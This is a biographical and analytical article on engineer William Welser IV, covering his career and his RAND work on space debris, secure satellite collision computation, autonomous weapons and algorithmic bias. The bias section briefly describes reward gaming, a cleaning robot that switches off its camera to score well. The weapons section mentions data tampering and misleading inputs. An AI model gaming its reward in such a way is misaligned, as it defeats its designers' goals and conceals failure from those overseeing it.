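# William Welser IV: From Air Force Engineer and RAND Department Director to Founder of Lotic.ai

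## Education and career from 2000 to the present

William (Bill) Welser IV is an American engineer and technology executive. He served as an officer in the US Air Force, directed the Engineering and Applied Sciences Department at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, and in 2020 co-founded Lotic.ai, a company that analyses people's spoken stories. Readers interested in artificial intelligence (AI) usually know him from two 2017 RAND publications that he wrote with his colleague Osonde Osoba. The better known, *An Intelligence in Our Image*, is about the errors and biases that arise when people leave decisions to algorithms.

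Most of the public record of Welser's career comes from him or from organisations that employed him. The fullest account is a director biography in *Vision Sensing Acquisition Corp* (Beattie, 2021), reproduced for investors when Welser was about to join that company's board. Staff directories and financial data services give many of the same dates, but they may well have copied them, so their agreement is weak evidence. Independent sources support a few points, chiefly his RAND reports, which a university library catalogues, and his board seat, which appears in securities filings. The evidence for his degrees, military projects and duties in each job comes from the biographies.

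### Chemical engineering and the Air Force

Welser studied chemical engineering at the University of Virginia from 1996 to 2000, according to *William (Bill) Welser IV*, an entry in The Org, an online directory of company staff. According to an undated profile in The CEO Magazine, he attended on a scholarship from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students as military officers while they take a degree. Welser gave an interview for the profile, apparently in early 2024.

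After graduating, he became an Air Force engineer and acquisition officer, a job that involves managing the development and purchase of equipment. Welser told the magazine that he first worked on a megawatt-class laser meant to destroy intercontinental ballistic missiles from a satellite, and then on mounting a laser weapon in the nose of a Boeing 747 for use against missiles and rockets in flight. The other biographies refer to next-generation technologies without mentioning lasers, but his postings are consistent with his account. *Dean's Corporate Advisory Board Member*, a profile published during his RAND years by UCLA Samueli, the engineering school of the University of California, Los Angeles, places him at the Space and Missile Systems Center and also, possibly later, at the Electronic Systems Center. The two centers developed and purchased space systems and electronics, respectively,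 for the Air Force.

According to the same profile, Air Force Space Command recognised him in 2004 with the Arthur S. Flemming Award for applied science, a prize for outstanding federal employees. The U.S. Air Force's *Officials announce Flemming award winners* (2005), the only official list to hand, names four winners from the service. Welser is not among them, and the winner in applied science is Paul Schirmer of Langley Air Force Base. The claim may still be true, since Space Command may have honoured Welser as its own candidate, or the award may belong to the previous year's round.

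While still in the Air Force, Welser earned a Master of Business Administration (2005 to 2007) and a master's in finance (2006 to 2007) at Boston College, according to The Org. He left the Air Force as a captain in 2007. The CEO Magazine gives his length of service as seven years, whereas ReD Associates' *Merging Human Insight With Technological Foresight* (2018), a later employer's announcement, gives eight. The figures probably differ because his service from 2000 to 2007 lasted about seven years but fell in eight calendar years.

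### RAND and its two kinds of management

Welser, who had been an Air Force officer and held two business degrees, joined RAND in 2008 and stayed for ten years. RAND, founded in 1948, carries out research meant to improve public policy. US government agencies, allied governments, foundations and private companies pay for the work. RAND also runs a graduate school and four federally funded research and development centres, which are independent bodies that do research for the US government and advise its leaders. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics and questions, so its researchers have less freedom than university academics to choose their subjects. This partly explains why Welser's projects there ranged from the maintenance of fighter aircraft to privacy on mobile phones.

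His main post is hard to understand without knowing that RAND manages people separately from projects. Researchers belong to departments. RAND's *Vice President Global Research Talent GRT*, a recent job notice, lists five departments, grouped mostly by field, such as one for engineering and applied sciences and another for economics, sociology and statistics. The vice president oversees these departments and is responsible for hiring, professional development and retention. Projects belong to research divisions, each covering a policy area or a group of clients. According to RAND, the divisions set a general research agenda, within which researchers can propose new projects and secure funding for them. RAND's *Leadership*, a list of its senior managers in 2026, reflects this structure by placing the head of research talent and the division directors under separate headings.

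Management writers call this arrangement a matrix. An engineer in Welser's department might have spent half the year on a study for the Air Force and the other half on one for a health agency, working under a different project leader each time but staying in the same department. The arrangement predates the departments' present names. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, an outside account by the professional society for operations research, reports that for much of RAND's history its departments followed academic disciplines, such as mathematics and physics, and that policy units and the federally funded centres now carry out the research.

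As director of Engineering and Applied Sciences, Welser was responsible for researchers and their careers. He did not control a research programme with its own clients, so he does not deserve credit for everything RAND's engineers published in those years. The Org also lists him as a mentor to research staff, which fits this kind of post.

Sources differ on how many people Welser directed. ReD Associates reported 350 professional research staff in March 2018, while UCLA Samueli reported roughly 185. The UCLA profile is undated but probably older, because its list of outlets that had covered his research is nearly the same as ReD's but lacks *WIRED*. The department may have grown or been reorganised, or the two sources may have counted part-time staff differently. The larger number is believable for the end of his tenure, because XPRIZE's *Dr. Chris Pernin*, a short biography of another director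 of the same department, gives its size as over 300 engineers and scientists. If RAND then had about 1,025 research staff, the number it reports in an overview of its work, a department of 350 held about a third of them.

Welser continued his own research while he ran the department. He told The CEO Magazine that he carried a full-time research portfolio while serving on the executive leadership. The description "full-time" is his own, but the UCLA profile does list four current research projects beside his duties as director, including a study of the companies that supply the US space sector. Pernin also did research for clients while he held the post, so Welser was not the only director to combine the two. The reports themselves are the firmest evidence for Welser's RAND years. The Online Books Page's *More about William IV Welser*, a catalogue at the University of Pennsylvania, lists several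 from 2014 on satellites and defence funding, each written with colleagues.

At RAND he was also a senior management scientist, a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, and co-founder and co-director of the RAND Impact Lab, according to the 2021 biography. The Org, a directory, also lists him as co-director of the lab, but he may have supplied that entry himself. Neither source describes what the lab did or gives the year he became head of the department. He gave up full-time employment at RAND in March 2018 but, according to the biography, continued as an adjunct (a part-time researcher outside the regular staff) and still had that status in 2021.

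### From ReD Associates to Nano

On 14 March 2018, ReD Associates announced that Welser and Dave Baiocchi would join as partners. ReD is a strategy consultancy with offices in Copenhagen and New York that applies social sciences such as anthropology to business problems. The technology company Cognizant owned part of it. Baiocchi, an optical scientist who had designed space telescopes, worked at RAND during the same decade as Welser and wrote reports with him. Mikkel Rasmussen, one of ReD's founders, said the firm had spent years looking for technologists like them and called the pair "quite a scoop".

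Welser's move to ReD was consistent with a view he had formed at RAND. He later told The CEO Magazine that he had come to think it impossible to discuss advanced technology and policy without asking how people would use the technology and what they wanted from it. In ReD's announcement, he made the related point that complex problems call for a mix of expertise. According to the 2021 biography, he was a senior partner at ReD and built a set of technology services for very large American companies.

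He left in January 2019, after some ten months. The CEO Magazine instead describes this period as a year-long sabbatical learning about ethnography and anthropology at a human-behaviour company in Copenhagen. ReD's account deserves more weight on the nature of the post because it dates from the week he joined and quotes a founder of the firm, and the later biography also records the partnership. He may still have seen the year as a sabbatical, particularly as he kept his adjunct post at RAND. More seriously, the magazine omits his next employer and goes straight from Copenhagen to Lotic.ai.

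From April 2019 to January 2020, Welser was chief technology officer and head of the laboratories at Nano Global Corporation, a private company in Austin, Texas. According to the 2021 biography, he was responsible for designing, building and testing products and preparing them for release to customers. Sources differ on what the company made. Zonebourse's *William Welser*, a page from a French-language financial data service, describes it as a supplier of germ-protection products. In July 2019, Nano (2019) announced that Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, would advise it on a platform to combine biological and clinical data and forecast the health of individuals or populations. The announcement is the better guide to Welser's time there because the company issued it midway through his tenure, but it describes plans and does not show that customers ever received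 the platform.

Alongside these jobs, Welser worked as an independent consultant in healthcare, finance and media. The 2021 biography dates this work from January 2018, about two months before he left full-time work at RAND. It credits him with a distributed ledger (a record that several parties maintain jointly) for cross-border transactions and with the design of a COVID-19 testing laboratory. It names no clients, so outsiders cannot check either project.

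### Lotic.ai and a seat on a board

Welser founded Lotic.ai with Jonathan Cohen in the spring of 2020 and became its chief executive and chief technology officer. The 2021 biography gives April as the starting month, and The Org gives May. Zonebourse gives 1 April, but nearly all its entries fall on the first of a month, which suggests that the day is a placeholder. April is slightly more likely, because the biography was prepared for investors only a year and a half after the founding. The two dates could also mark different steps, such as the start of work and the company's formal registration.

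In October 2021 he also became a director of Vision Sensing Acquisition Corp., a blank-check company. Such a company has no operations of its own. It raises money on the stock market to merge with a private company, and returns the money to its shareholders if it doesn't find one in time. An ownership report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which GuruFocus' *William Iv Welser* indexes, lists him as a director on 29 October 2021, and Zonebourse gives the same date. The board classed him as independent, and he served on its audit and compensation committees.

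The company never completed a merger. Beattie's page records a proposed $380 million combination with Newsight Imaging, a maker of image-sensor chips. That deal ended in December 2023, and a second, with the South Korean biotechnology company Mediforum, ended in August 2024. On the same day, Vision Sensing announced a non-binding letter of intent with a third company, Convergence CT. Two months later it announced its liquidation, with a payment to shareholders of about $11.84 a share. Zonebourse still shows the directorship as active, which is a good reason to treat its other entries with care. The post had little to do with Welser's research or with Lotic.ai, and is useful to a biographer mainly for the long account of his career given to investors.

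As far as available sources show, Lotic.ai remains Welser's main occupation. The company's undated leadership page, *When Science Meets Engineering and Art*, lists him as chief executive, chief technology officer and co-founder. No dated source from 2026 confirms that he still holds all three titles or reports that he has left.

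## Research on space debris, satellites and military AI

Before he wrote about artificial intelligence, Welser worked largely on satellites. He did much of that work with Dave Baiocchi, who later moved with him to ReD Associates. They began by studying the debris that threatens spacecraft.

### Lessons for space debris from other industries

Orbital debris consists of dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments of both. In low orbit these objects travel at 7 or 8 kilometres a second, so even a small one can wreck a spacecraft. In 2010 the US catalogue held about 20,000 objects wider than 10 centimetres, most of them debris, and NASA estimated that another 500,000 measured between 1 and 10 centimetres. Two recent events had added thousands of fragments. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a weapons test, and in 2009 an American Iridium satellite and a defunct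 Russian one, Cosmos 2251, collided by accident.

*Confronting Space Debris* (Baiocchi and Welser, 2010) examined how other industries had dealt with problems similar to space debris. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US military, funded the study while it was considering whether to invest in machines to remove debris. Baiocchi and Welser spent three months reading widely and interviewing experts.

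They looked for problems that shared four features with debris. Existing norms of behaviour do not contain the problem, and ignoring it puts third parties at serious risk. Someone will always break the rules, on purpose or by accident. Nobody can fully solve the problem, because its root cause is too difficult or expensive to remove. They chose nine cases: acid rain, airline security, asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer), hazardous waste, oil spills, radon (a radioactive gas that collects in houses), email spam and US border control.

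Baiocchi and Welser left out global warming because they could not find sources that both sides of the political debate accepted. They conceded that this removed their most international case, but argued that the factories behind acid rain look after their own interests much as states do. That argument is not very convincing, because no authority can fine the states that launch satellites the way the US government can fine a factory.

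They drew a four-stage framework from the nine cases, with each stage more forceful than the one before. A community identifies and measures the problem, agrees on norms, adopts rules and incentives to prevent further harm (mitigation), and finally acts to undo harm already done (remediation). It moves to the next stage when the harm exceeds what people will tolerate. In their example, lorries occasionally spill a chemical that everyone thinks is harmless, and the town puts up with the traffic jams. Then a scientist shows that the chemical can kill. The spills are no more frequent, but people now want half as many, so the fleet manager has to pay for repairs and threaten to dismiss careless drivers. Success means reducing the harm to a level people accept, which may be well above zero.

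Baiocchi and Welser drew on radon and acid rain policy to judge what kind of rules would suit debris. For radon, the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended a limit and relied on publicity, with no penalties. Baiocchi and Welser thought this tolerable because a homeowner who ignores the advice mainly endangers one household, but unsuitable for orbit, where one operator's fragments threaten everybody. They recommended following the US approach to acid rain, which started with binding rules and later added a market in emission allowances.

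Baiocchi and Welser followed the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico from its start on 20 April 2010 until the end of May. They counted ten attempts to stop or slow the leak, none of which changed the rate of the spill in the first 40 days. One was a containment dome, a device the industry had used for decades in shallow water. Nobody had tested it at 5,000 feet, where crystals of gas and water clogged it. The two men saw a close parallel with orbit, another harsh environment, where they expected remotely controlled robots to do the work in the near term.

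They therefore thought the risk from debris did not yet justify an operational clean-up system, but they recommended building a prototype and testing it in realistic conditions, so that something would be ready after a catastrophe. In the meantime, they wanted stronger mitigation and a common measure of risk, such as the number of impacts per square metre per year on a sample of satellites. If a clean-up became necessary, they suggested modelling it on Superfund, the US programme that makes polluters pay for cleaning up toxic sites.

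Analogies can reveal options and warnings that specialists have missed. The dome's failure shows that an untested remedy may not work, but not how likely failure is in orbit. Nor can nine cases chosen for their resemblance to debris show that a policy will work there. The Superfund, for example, depends on a government that can assign liability and on knowing who the polluter was, but most small fragments of debris are not even catalogued.

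The report's weakest argument is Baiocchi and Welser's claim that private industry would already have developed a remedy if debris posed an unacceptable risk. A company that cleans up an orbit bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors, so it may hold back even when the total risk is large. Baiocchi and Welser also warned that people underestimate dangers they cannot see, such as debris, which is another reason low spending is poor evidence of low risk.

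Later events support some of the report's claims. Garber and Rand (2022) recount in *A Montreal Protocol for Space Junk?* that Russia destroyed its defunct satellite Cosmos 1408 in a weapons test in November 2021, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their spacecraft. This fits the report's prediction that someone will always break the rules, but fits less well with its claim that mitigation works when those who cause the harm also suffer from it, because two of the people sheltering were Russian cosmonauts. Garber and Rand used the treaty that phased out CFCs as their model. CFCs were among the nine cases in the 2010 report, but Baiocchi and Welser did not examine them at length, and so passed over an obvious example of states agreeing to stop polluting something they share.

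They also said that if someone suddenly launched 1,000 microsatellites, the community would have to start again from the first stage. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) cites European Space Agency figures from April 2026 of about 17,610 satellites in space and 1.2 million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimetres.

### Computing the risk of a collision without sharing orbits

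An operator can also avoid a collision by moving its satellite, if it is warned in time. The main source of warnings is the US military's Space Surveillance Network, which observes satellites from outside. In *Achieving Higher-Fidelity Conjunction Analyses Using Cryptography to Improve Information Sharing* (2014), Hemenway, Welser and Baiocchi wrote that the network's data are less accurate than readings from a satellite's own instruments and cannot be used to predict when an operator will fire the thrusters. For Global Positioning System satellites, using the operator's data reduced the average position error by 88 percent.

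Operators nevertheless avoid sharing their satellites' precise orbits. Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions* says that companies worry rivals could work out what their satellites can do, and that governments worry about national security. The article cites the 2009 collision as an example of the harm this secrecy can cause. Ground-based telescopes indicated that the two satellites would miss each other, but instrument data from either one would have indicated otherwise.

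The usual remedy is a trusted intermediary. From 2010 the company Analytical Graphics ran a data centre for an association of operators, who shared their private orbital data and received warnings in return. But some operators will not share their data with any outsider, and those that share it pay a premium. Hemenway and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether cryptography could replace the intermediary.

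The calculation itself is a standard one. Each operator has an estimate of where its satellite will be at the moment of closest approach, and a measure of how wrong that estimate may be. Engineers usually describe the error with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in the satellites' relative position is the sum of the two uncertainties. *Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data* (2025) follows the common convention of shrinking one satellite to a point and giving the other the combined radius R = r₁ + r₂. Viewed along the direction of their relative motion, the satellites collide if the point falls inside a disk of radius R. The probability is therefore the part of the Gaussian that lies over the disk:

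P = 1 / (2π√|C|) × ∬ exp(−½ (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)) dx, over all x with |x| ≤ R

Here m is the predicted miss, measured in the plane of the disk, and C is the combined covariance matrix, a table of how large the errors are in each direction and how they vary together.

A hypothetical example shows why accuracy matters. Suppose the combined radius is 10 metres, the predicted miss is 50 metres and the typical error in each direction is 1,000 metres. The chance of a collision is then about 1 in 20,000. If better data cut the error by 88 percent, to 120 metres, and the predicted miss stays at 50 metres, the chance rises to about 1 in 310, and the operator would probably want to move the satellite. If the predicted miss is 500 metres, the same improvement lowers the chance from about 1 in 23,000 to about 1 in 1.7 million, and the operator can save fuel.

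Secure multiparty computation lets the operators calculate P without showing each other their inputs. One method is secret sharing, in which each party splits its number into random-looking pieces. In an example that is not from the RAND report, operator A holds 7, operator B holds 5, and they do all sums modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits.

- A picks 62 at random, keeps it, and sends B 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which counts as 7.
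- B picks 31 at random, sends it to A, and keeps 74, because 31 + 74 = 105, which counts as 5.
- A adds the pieces it holds: 62 + 31 = 93.
- B does the same: 45 + 74 = 119, which counts as 19.
- The two results add up to 112, which counts as 12, the correct sum of 7 and 5.

Each operator receives a random number as its piece, which reveals nothing about the other's secret. If the operators revealed the total, A could subtract 7 and learn B's number, so in a real protocol they leave intermediate results split and combine the pieces only for the final probability. Multiplication is harder than addition because it mixes pieces held by different parties, who have to exchange further messages. Hemenway and colleagues describe how to turn the integral into a long series of additions and multiplications, which makes the method workable but slow.

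An ordinary calculation takes milliseconds, while the secure version took 90 seconds on commodity hardware, according to Scientific American. A later paper by Welser and three co-authors, *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu et al., 2016), describes a version for two operators who have no third party to help them. It reports a running time of a few minutes on a commodity laptop. The basic protocol protects against participants who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, and the paper adds checks to stop those who cheat.

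Whether this is fast enough depends on how many pairs of satellites need checking. The Analytical Graphics data centre ran 300 precise analyses twice a day, which would take one computer 15 hours a day at 90 seconds each. Checking every pair among 17,610 satellites would take that computer more than 400 years. Operators would have to use public data to find the close approaches and run the secure calculation only on those.

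Speed may not be the main obstacle to adoption. In a separate RAND report for DARPA, Libicki, Tkacheva and colleagues (2014), including Hemenway, judged that the decision to adopt such technology would often be a close call. Parties that trust each other can share their data directly, while parties with no trust have no reason to believe each other's inputs, which cryptography hides but does not verify. Operators might also accept some leakage or look for a more trustworthy intermediary.

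In *The Final Security Frontier* (2026), Brandon, Stillman and colleagues make a different criticism of earlier work on secure collision analysis. They argue that there is little point in hiding a satellite's position, because ground stations can observe it, but that the covariance matrix needs protection, because it can reveal the quality of the satellite's sensors. This is a good point about present positions but a weaker one about planned manoeuvres, which nobody can observe in advance. Brandon and colleagues accept that some operators need to keep future locations secret.

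No available source shows an operator using such a scheme routinely, and Scientific American reported that nobody was using the protocols in practice. The closest thing to a product since then is another group's system, ShareSat, which the Estonian company Cybernetica is developing in a European Space Agency programme. ShareSat is based on Sharemind, the software Kamm and Willemson (2013) used in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* to show, before the RAND report appeared, that the secure calculation was feasible. In October 2025 Cybernetica described ShareSat as validated in the laboratory and was looking for a collision-warning service willing to integrate it. In 2026 Varkel was still improving how ShareSat estimates positions between measurements.

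Welser's group applied the same idea to faults. *Satellite Anomalies* (2014), which he wrote with David Galvan, Hemenway and Baiocchi, is about the benefits of a central database of satellite malfunctions and how operators could contribute to it securely. A shared record could help an operator tell whether others have had the same fault in the same part of space, but few companies want customers or rivals to know their satellites are failing. The Online Books Page also lists his work outside the space field, including *Authorities and Options for Funding USSOCOM Operations* (2014), which he wrote with four colleagues about how to pay for US Special Operations Command's operations.

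### The argument against banning autonomous weapons

Welser's first prominent piece on AI was *Should We Fear an AI Arms Race?*, an opinion article he wrote with Andrew Lohn and Andrew Parasiliti, which the news site Defense One published in February 2016. It was a reply to a July 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of a military AI arms race and called for a ban on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak also signed the letter. The signatories accepted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owned the machines, but argued that this would make it easier to go to war.

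They first argued that a ban makes sense only if a technology's risks exceed its benefits under every milder option and the ban would significantly reduce those risks. Leaving a technology unregulated makes sense only if its risks are negligible or every possible rule would reduce the benefits more than the risks. They concluded that AI weapons justified neither approach. They wrote that greater precision could spare civilians, greater speed could stop some attacks, and autonomy could keep soldiers off the battlefield. They also considered five kinds of risk and gave a reason for thinking each was manageable "for now".

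| Risk | Their answer in 2016 | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Machines are so unlikely to turn on their makers in the near term that the risk is arguably negligible | Has not held up |
| Hacking | AI is not necessarily easier to hack, since it is hard to write malware for a machine that configured its own algorithm | Has not held up |
| Targeting | Humans should usually decide, with exceptions where speed can limit harm | Sound as a principle, hard to apply |
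| Mistakes | Well-tested machines are almost always more reliable than people, but many could make the same error at once | The warning has held up better than the reassurance |
| Liability | Hold the commander responsible, perhaps with the manufacturer paying | Still only a proposal |

The answer on control has held up worst. By 2026 the leading AI companies treated keeping control of their strongest systems as a practical problem rather than fiction. The three men limited their claim to the near term and may have been right about the years just after 2016, but the claim no longer supports a case against a ban. On hacking, they overlooked attacks that need no malware, such as tampering with the data a system learns from or showing it an input designed to mislead it.

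On targeting, they wanted standards specifying how certain a machine must be, and in which situations, before it could act alone. They also suggested that AI with only non-lethal weapons might provide nearly all the benefits. Many governments already accepted some automatic defence. Sauer (2016), who favours a ban in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, notes that ships' guns and Israel's Iron Dome can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. Mobile weapons that search for targets among civilians are a harder case, and Sauer doubts that software can make the judgements the laws of war require there.

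Their best observation was that human errors are usually isolated, whereas identical machines may all fail together. They wrote that an AI that mistook a brand of firework for a bomb could endanger many people on the same holiday. They proposed varying how the systems are trained. This matters more in 2026, when a few models underlie many products. Sauer adds that two hostile armies' systems may react to each other at high speed in ways that neither side could have rehearsed, a danger that testing cannot remove.

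He also calls liability an accountability gap, because no one can court-martial a machine. Assigning responsibility to the commander formally closes the gap, but it may not be fair to punish an officer for an error the officer could not foresee or prevent.

Despite the article's title, none of its five reasons is about an arms race. Lohn, Parasiliti and Welser quoted the letter's warning that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for war, but did not answer it. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, showed why the worry was serious in March 2016, when he said that the United States would not give machines lethal authority but might face a competitor more willing to do so. The article also omits what may be the best argument for its position. Sauer, who wanted a ban, admits that full autonomy may require only flipping a software switch, which would make violations very hard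 to detect. A ban might then fail to meet the article's own requirement that it significantly reduce the risks.

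## The 2017 studies of AI risk with Osonde Osoba

Osonde Osoba completed a doctorate at the University of Southern California in 2013, according to USC Viterbi's *Part-Time Lecturer of Electrical and Computer Engineering*, and worked at RAND on machine learning and public policy. Like Welser, he taught at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, according to XPRIZE's *Dr. Osonde Osoba*.

In *An Intelligence in Our Image* (2017), Osoba and Welser reviewed what researchers and journalists had found about errors and bias in algorithms, and added one simulation of their own. Donations from the advisory board of RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security paid for the RAND report, which no government client had commissioned. Its sponsor at the center was Andrew Parasiliti, who had written the Defense One article on autonomous weapons with Welser the year before.

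### How an algorithm can be correct and still unfair

Osoba and Welser use "artificial agent" for any automated decision aid, from a fixed formula to a system that learns. Fixed formulas are fairly easy to check. A program that calculates income tax, for example, is right if it follows the tax code. A learning system can pass such a check and still behave badly, because its behaviour also depends on what it has learned. Microsoft's chatbot Tay worked as its engineers intended and had raised no concerns in extensive testing, but Twitter users then taught it to make offensive statements. By 2017 Welser was more cautious about testing than he had been in Defense One, where he argued that well-tested machines are almost always more reliable than people.

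The most basic cause of such failures is the data a system learns from, which Osoba and Welser call its data diet. Much of this data records human behaviour, so a system that learns it accurately also learns the prejudices in it. Gaps in the data also cause harm. One city looked for potholes using data from residents' smartphones, a method that would have overlooked poorer districts, where fewer people owned smartphones at the time.

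Better data would not settle everything, because people often disagree about the right answer. An engineer can check whether a program has sorted a list, but whether a search suggestion is defamatory or a swear word acceptable depends on norms with no exact boundary. Osoba and Welser point out that the law has centuries of practice with such norms, and they adopt its concept of disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose tests had nothing to do with the job and disadvantaged black applicants.

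Minorities face a further, purely statistical problem. The typical error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. A lender with records of 10,000 borrowers from one group and 100 from another will therefore estimate the smaller group's default rate about ten times less precisely, even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

Designers can also reward the wrong thing. Many systems learn by adjusting their behaviour to earn a higher score, or reward, but the score may be a poor measure of what the designer wants. A cleaning robot that earns points for seeing little dirt could switch off its camera. People do something similar when they discover which irrelevant signals improve their credit score.

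Osoba and Welser explain why removing sensitive facts such as race from the data, the usual safeguard against discrimination, often fails. A learning system can infer the missing fact from related ones, much as a US postal code gives a fair idea of a household's income. Legislators will find it harder to ban these inferences than the explicit use of race. The ability to infer missing facts also weakens the protection that anonymous data offers. Welser returned to the subject of personal data at Lotic.ai.

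This explanation of how things go wrong is persuasive, and most of it still applies to the AI systems of 2026. But a collection of failures can't show how common failure is, or that an algorithm is worse than the official it replaces. Osoba and Welser accept that people have comparable biases, but they reply that it is harder to say who is accountable when an algorithm decides. That is a good reason for concern, though it doesn't show whether the algorithm or the official is fairer.

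### Patrols that produce their own evidence

In the simulation, two groups commit crimes at the same rate, but the police cannot detect every crime and they watch one group more closely. The system then updates its level of vigilance 20 times, each time increasing it where past records suggest more crime. The gap between the two groups' recorded enforcement rates keeps widening, and the growing record looks like objective evidence for policing the same group even harder.

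Osoba and Welser note that a similar rule might be sensible for an oil company, which wants to drill where it has found oil before. But people expect the police to enforce the law in proportion to crime, a duty the oil company doesn't have.

A small example, which is not from the RAND report, illustrates the mechanism. Districts A and B each have 100 crimes, and the percentage of crimes the police record in each district is half that district's percentage of the patrols. If A gets 60 percent of the patrols and B gets 40 percent, the police record 30 crimes in A and 20 in B.

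Suppose they now reallocate patrols in proportion to the records. A has 30 of the 50 recorded crimes, so it again gets 60 percent of the patrols, and the next round produces the same figures. The gap stays frozen, and nothing in the crime counts reveals that the districts are alike. If the police instead move another 10 percent of all patrols each round to the district with the higher count, the gap widens:

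| Round | Patrols in A and B | Crimes recorded in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% and 40% | 30 and 20 |
| 2 | 70% and 30% | 35 and 15 |
| 3 | 80% and 20% | 40 and 10 |
| 4 | 90% and 10% | 45 and 5 |

In the round 4 records, A appears to have nine times as much crime as B. The total has stayed at 50, so in this example the police have gained nothing from the change. They could have found the mistake in round 1 by dividing each count by the district's share of patrols, since 30 ÷ 0.6 and 20 ÷ 0.4 both equal 50.

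Whether the gap stays the same or grows therefore depends on the updating rule as well as the unequal start. Osoba and Welser describe their rule only in words, so it is hard for others to test how much their result depends on it. They did show that a reasonable-looking rule can produce unequal enforcement even when there is no difference in crime. Determining whether a particular police force has this problem would require its patrol data.

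### The dispute over COMPAS

Osoba and Welser used COMPAS as a real example. The company Northpointe sold this score to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and courts across the United States used it in sentencing and parole hearings. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the score correctly predicted reoffending 61 percent of the time, but violent reoffending only 20 percent of the time.

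According to figures that Osoba and Welser quote, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated a higher risk of violent reoffending. White reoffenders were wrongly rated low risk 63.2 percent more often than black reoffenders.

Northpointe replied that its score was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races. ProPublica's own analysis supports the claim that it was equally predictive, since about 60 percent of both black and white defendants rated higher risk went on to commit new crimes.

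Both sets of figures can be right. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 defendants, 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, the score flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

- In group A it flags 500 people: 300 who will reoffend and 200 who won't. Those 200 are 40 percent of the 500 people who stay out of trouble.
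- In group B it flags 300 people: 180 who will reoffend and 120 who won't. Those 120 are only about 17 percent of the 700 who stay out of trouble.

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get one. The general relationship is

F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

where F is the share of harmless people the score flags, p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders the score flags. If p differs between two groups while v and s are the same, F has to differ too, unless v is 1 and no flag is ever wrong. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a more general proof of this kind in 2017. By the time Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) wrote *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, they could call the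 conflict between the main fairness measures very well known.

Osoba and Welser wrote that ProPublica had reported "extreme systematic bias", but they did not mention Northpointe's defence, so their account was one-sided. They discussed a trade-off between fairness and accuracy but overlooked the trade-off between different kinds of fairness, which is central to this dispute.

Osoba and Welser's general point about missing ground truth still suggests a good answer to Northpointe. ProPublica counted new arrests, which depend on where the police are looking as well as on what people do. If the police watch one group more closely, as in the simulation, that group's recorded reoffending will be too high. A score can then look equally reliable for both groups because the data used to test it came from the same skewed policing. Nobody can tell from the Broward County figures alone how large this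 effect was.

### Audits and regulatory restraint

Osoba and Welser propose several remedies. Some are statistical, such as adjusting a system's inputs so that its results no longer depend on race, which usually makes the system somewhat less accurate. They also want the public to be more sceptical of algorithms, to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. They recommend that companies disclose when an algorithm has made a decision and hire a wider range of people to design these systems.

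In the longer term, Osoba and Welser hope for systems that can explain what caused a decision. They illustrate the need with *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a death penalty case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1987. The defence relied on a study of sentencing in Georgia that covered about 230 variables and found that race multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3 in otherwise comparable cases. The Court let the sentence stand because the study did not prove that race had affected McCleskey's own case.

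Osoba and Welser consider three broad responses in their conclusion. They think avoiding algorithms is probably impossible, because there is too much data to handle without them. Making algorithms transparent helps less than people expect, since modern systems may be too complex to understand even when everyone can inspect them. They therefore prefer algorithm audits, which can assess a system by the fairness of its results without examining its inner workings. They argue that people judge one another in much the same way, by actions rather than thoughts.

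This advice is practical, and an outsider can often follow it without the company's code. But it works less well for the two cases Osoba and Welser rely on most. An audit of results yields statistical evidence of a disparity, which the Court found insufficient in *McCleskey*. The auditor also has to choose a measure of fairness, and whether COMPAS passes depends on that choice.

Osoba and Welser were cautious about making audits compulsory. They warned that risks would persist while artificial agents remained unregulated, but they also called for "a healthy dose of regulatory restraint", because any rule would impose somebody's values and society had not decided whose. In April 2017 Welser told Education Week that it was too early to regulate educational software or require tests for disparate impact across the board (Herold, *Algorithmic Bias a Rising Concern for Ed-Tech Field, RAND Researchers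 Say*, 2017). He wanted the field to agree first on when a product needs a test, and asked whether that should be when 300 children use it or 100,000. He also discussed the report in an interview on the Arizona radio station KJZZ, *Algorithms May Not Lie, But They Can Have Bias* (Brodie).

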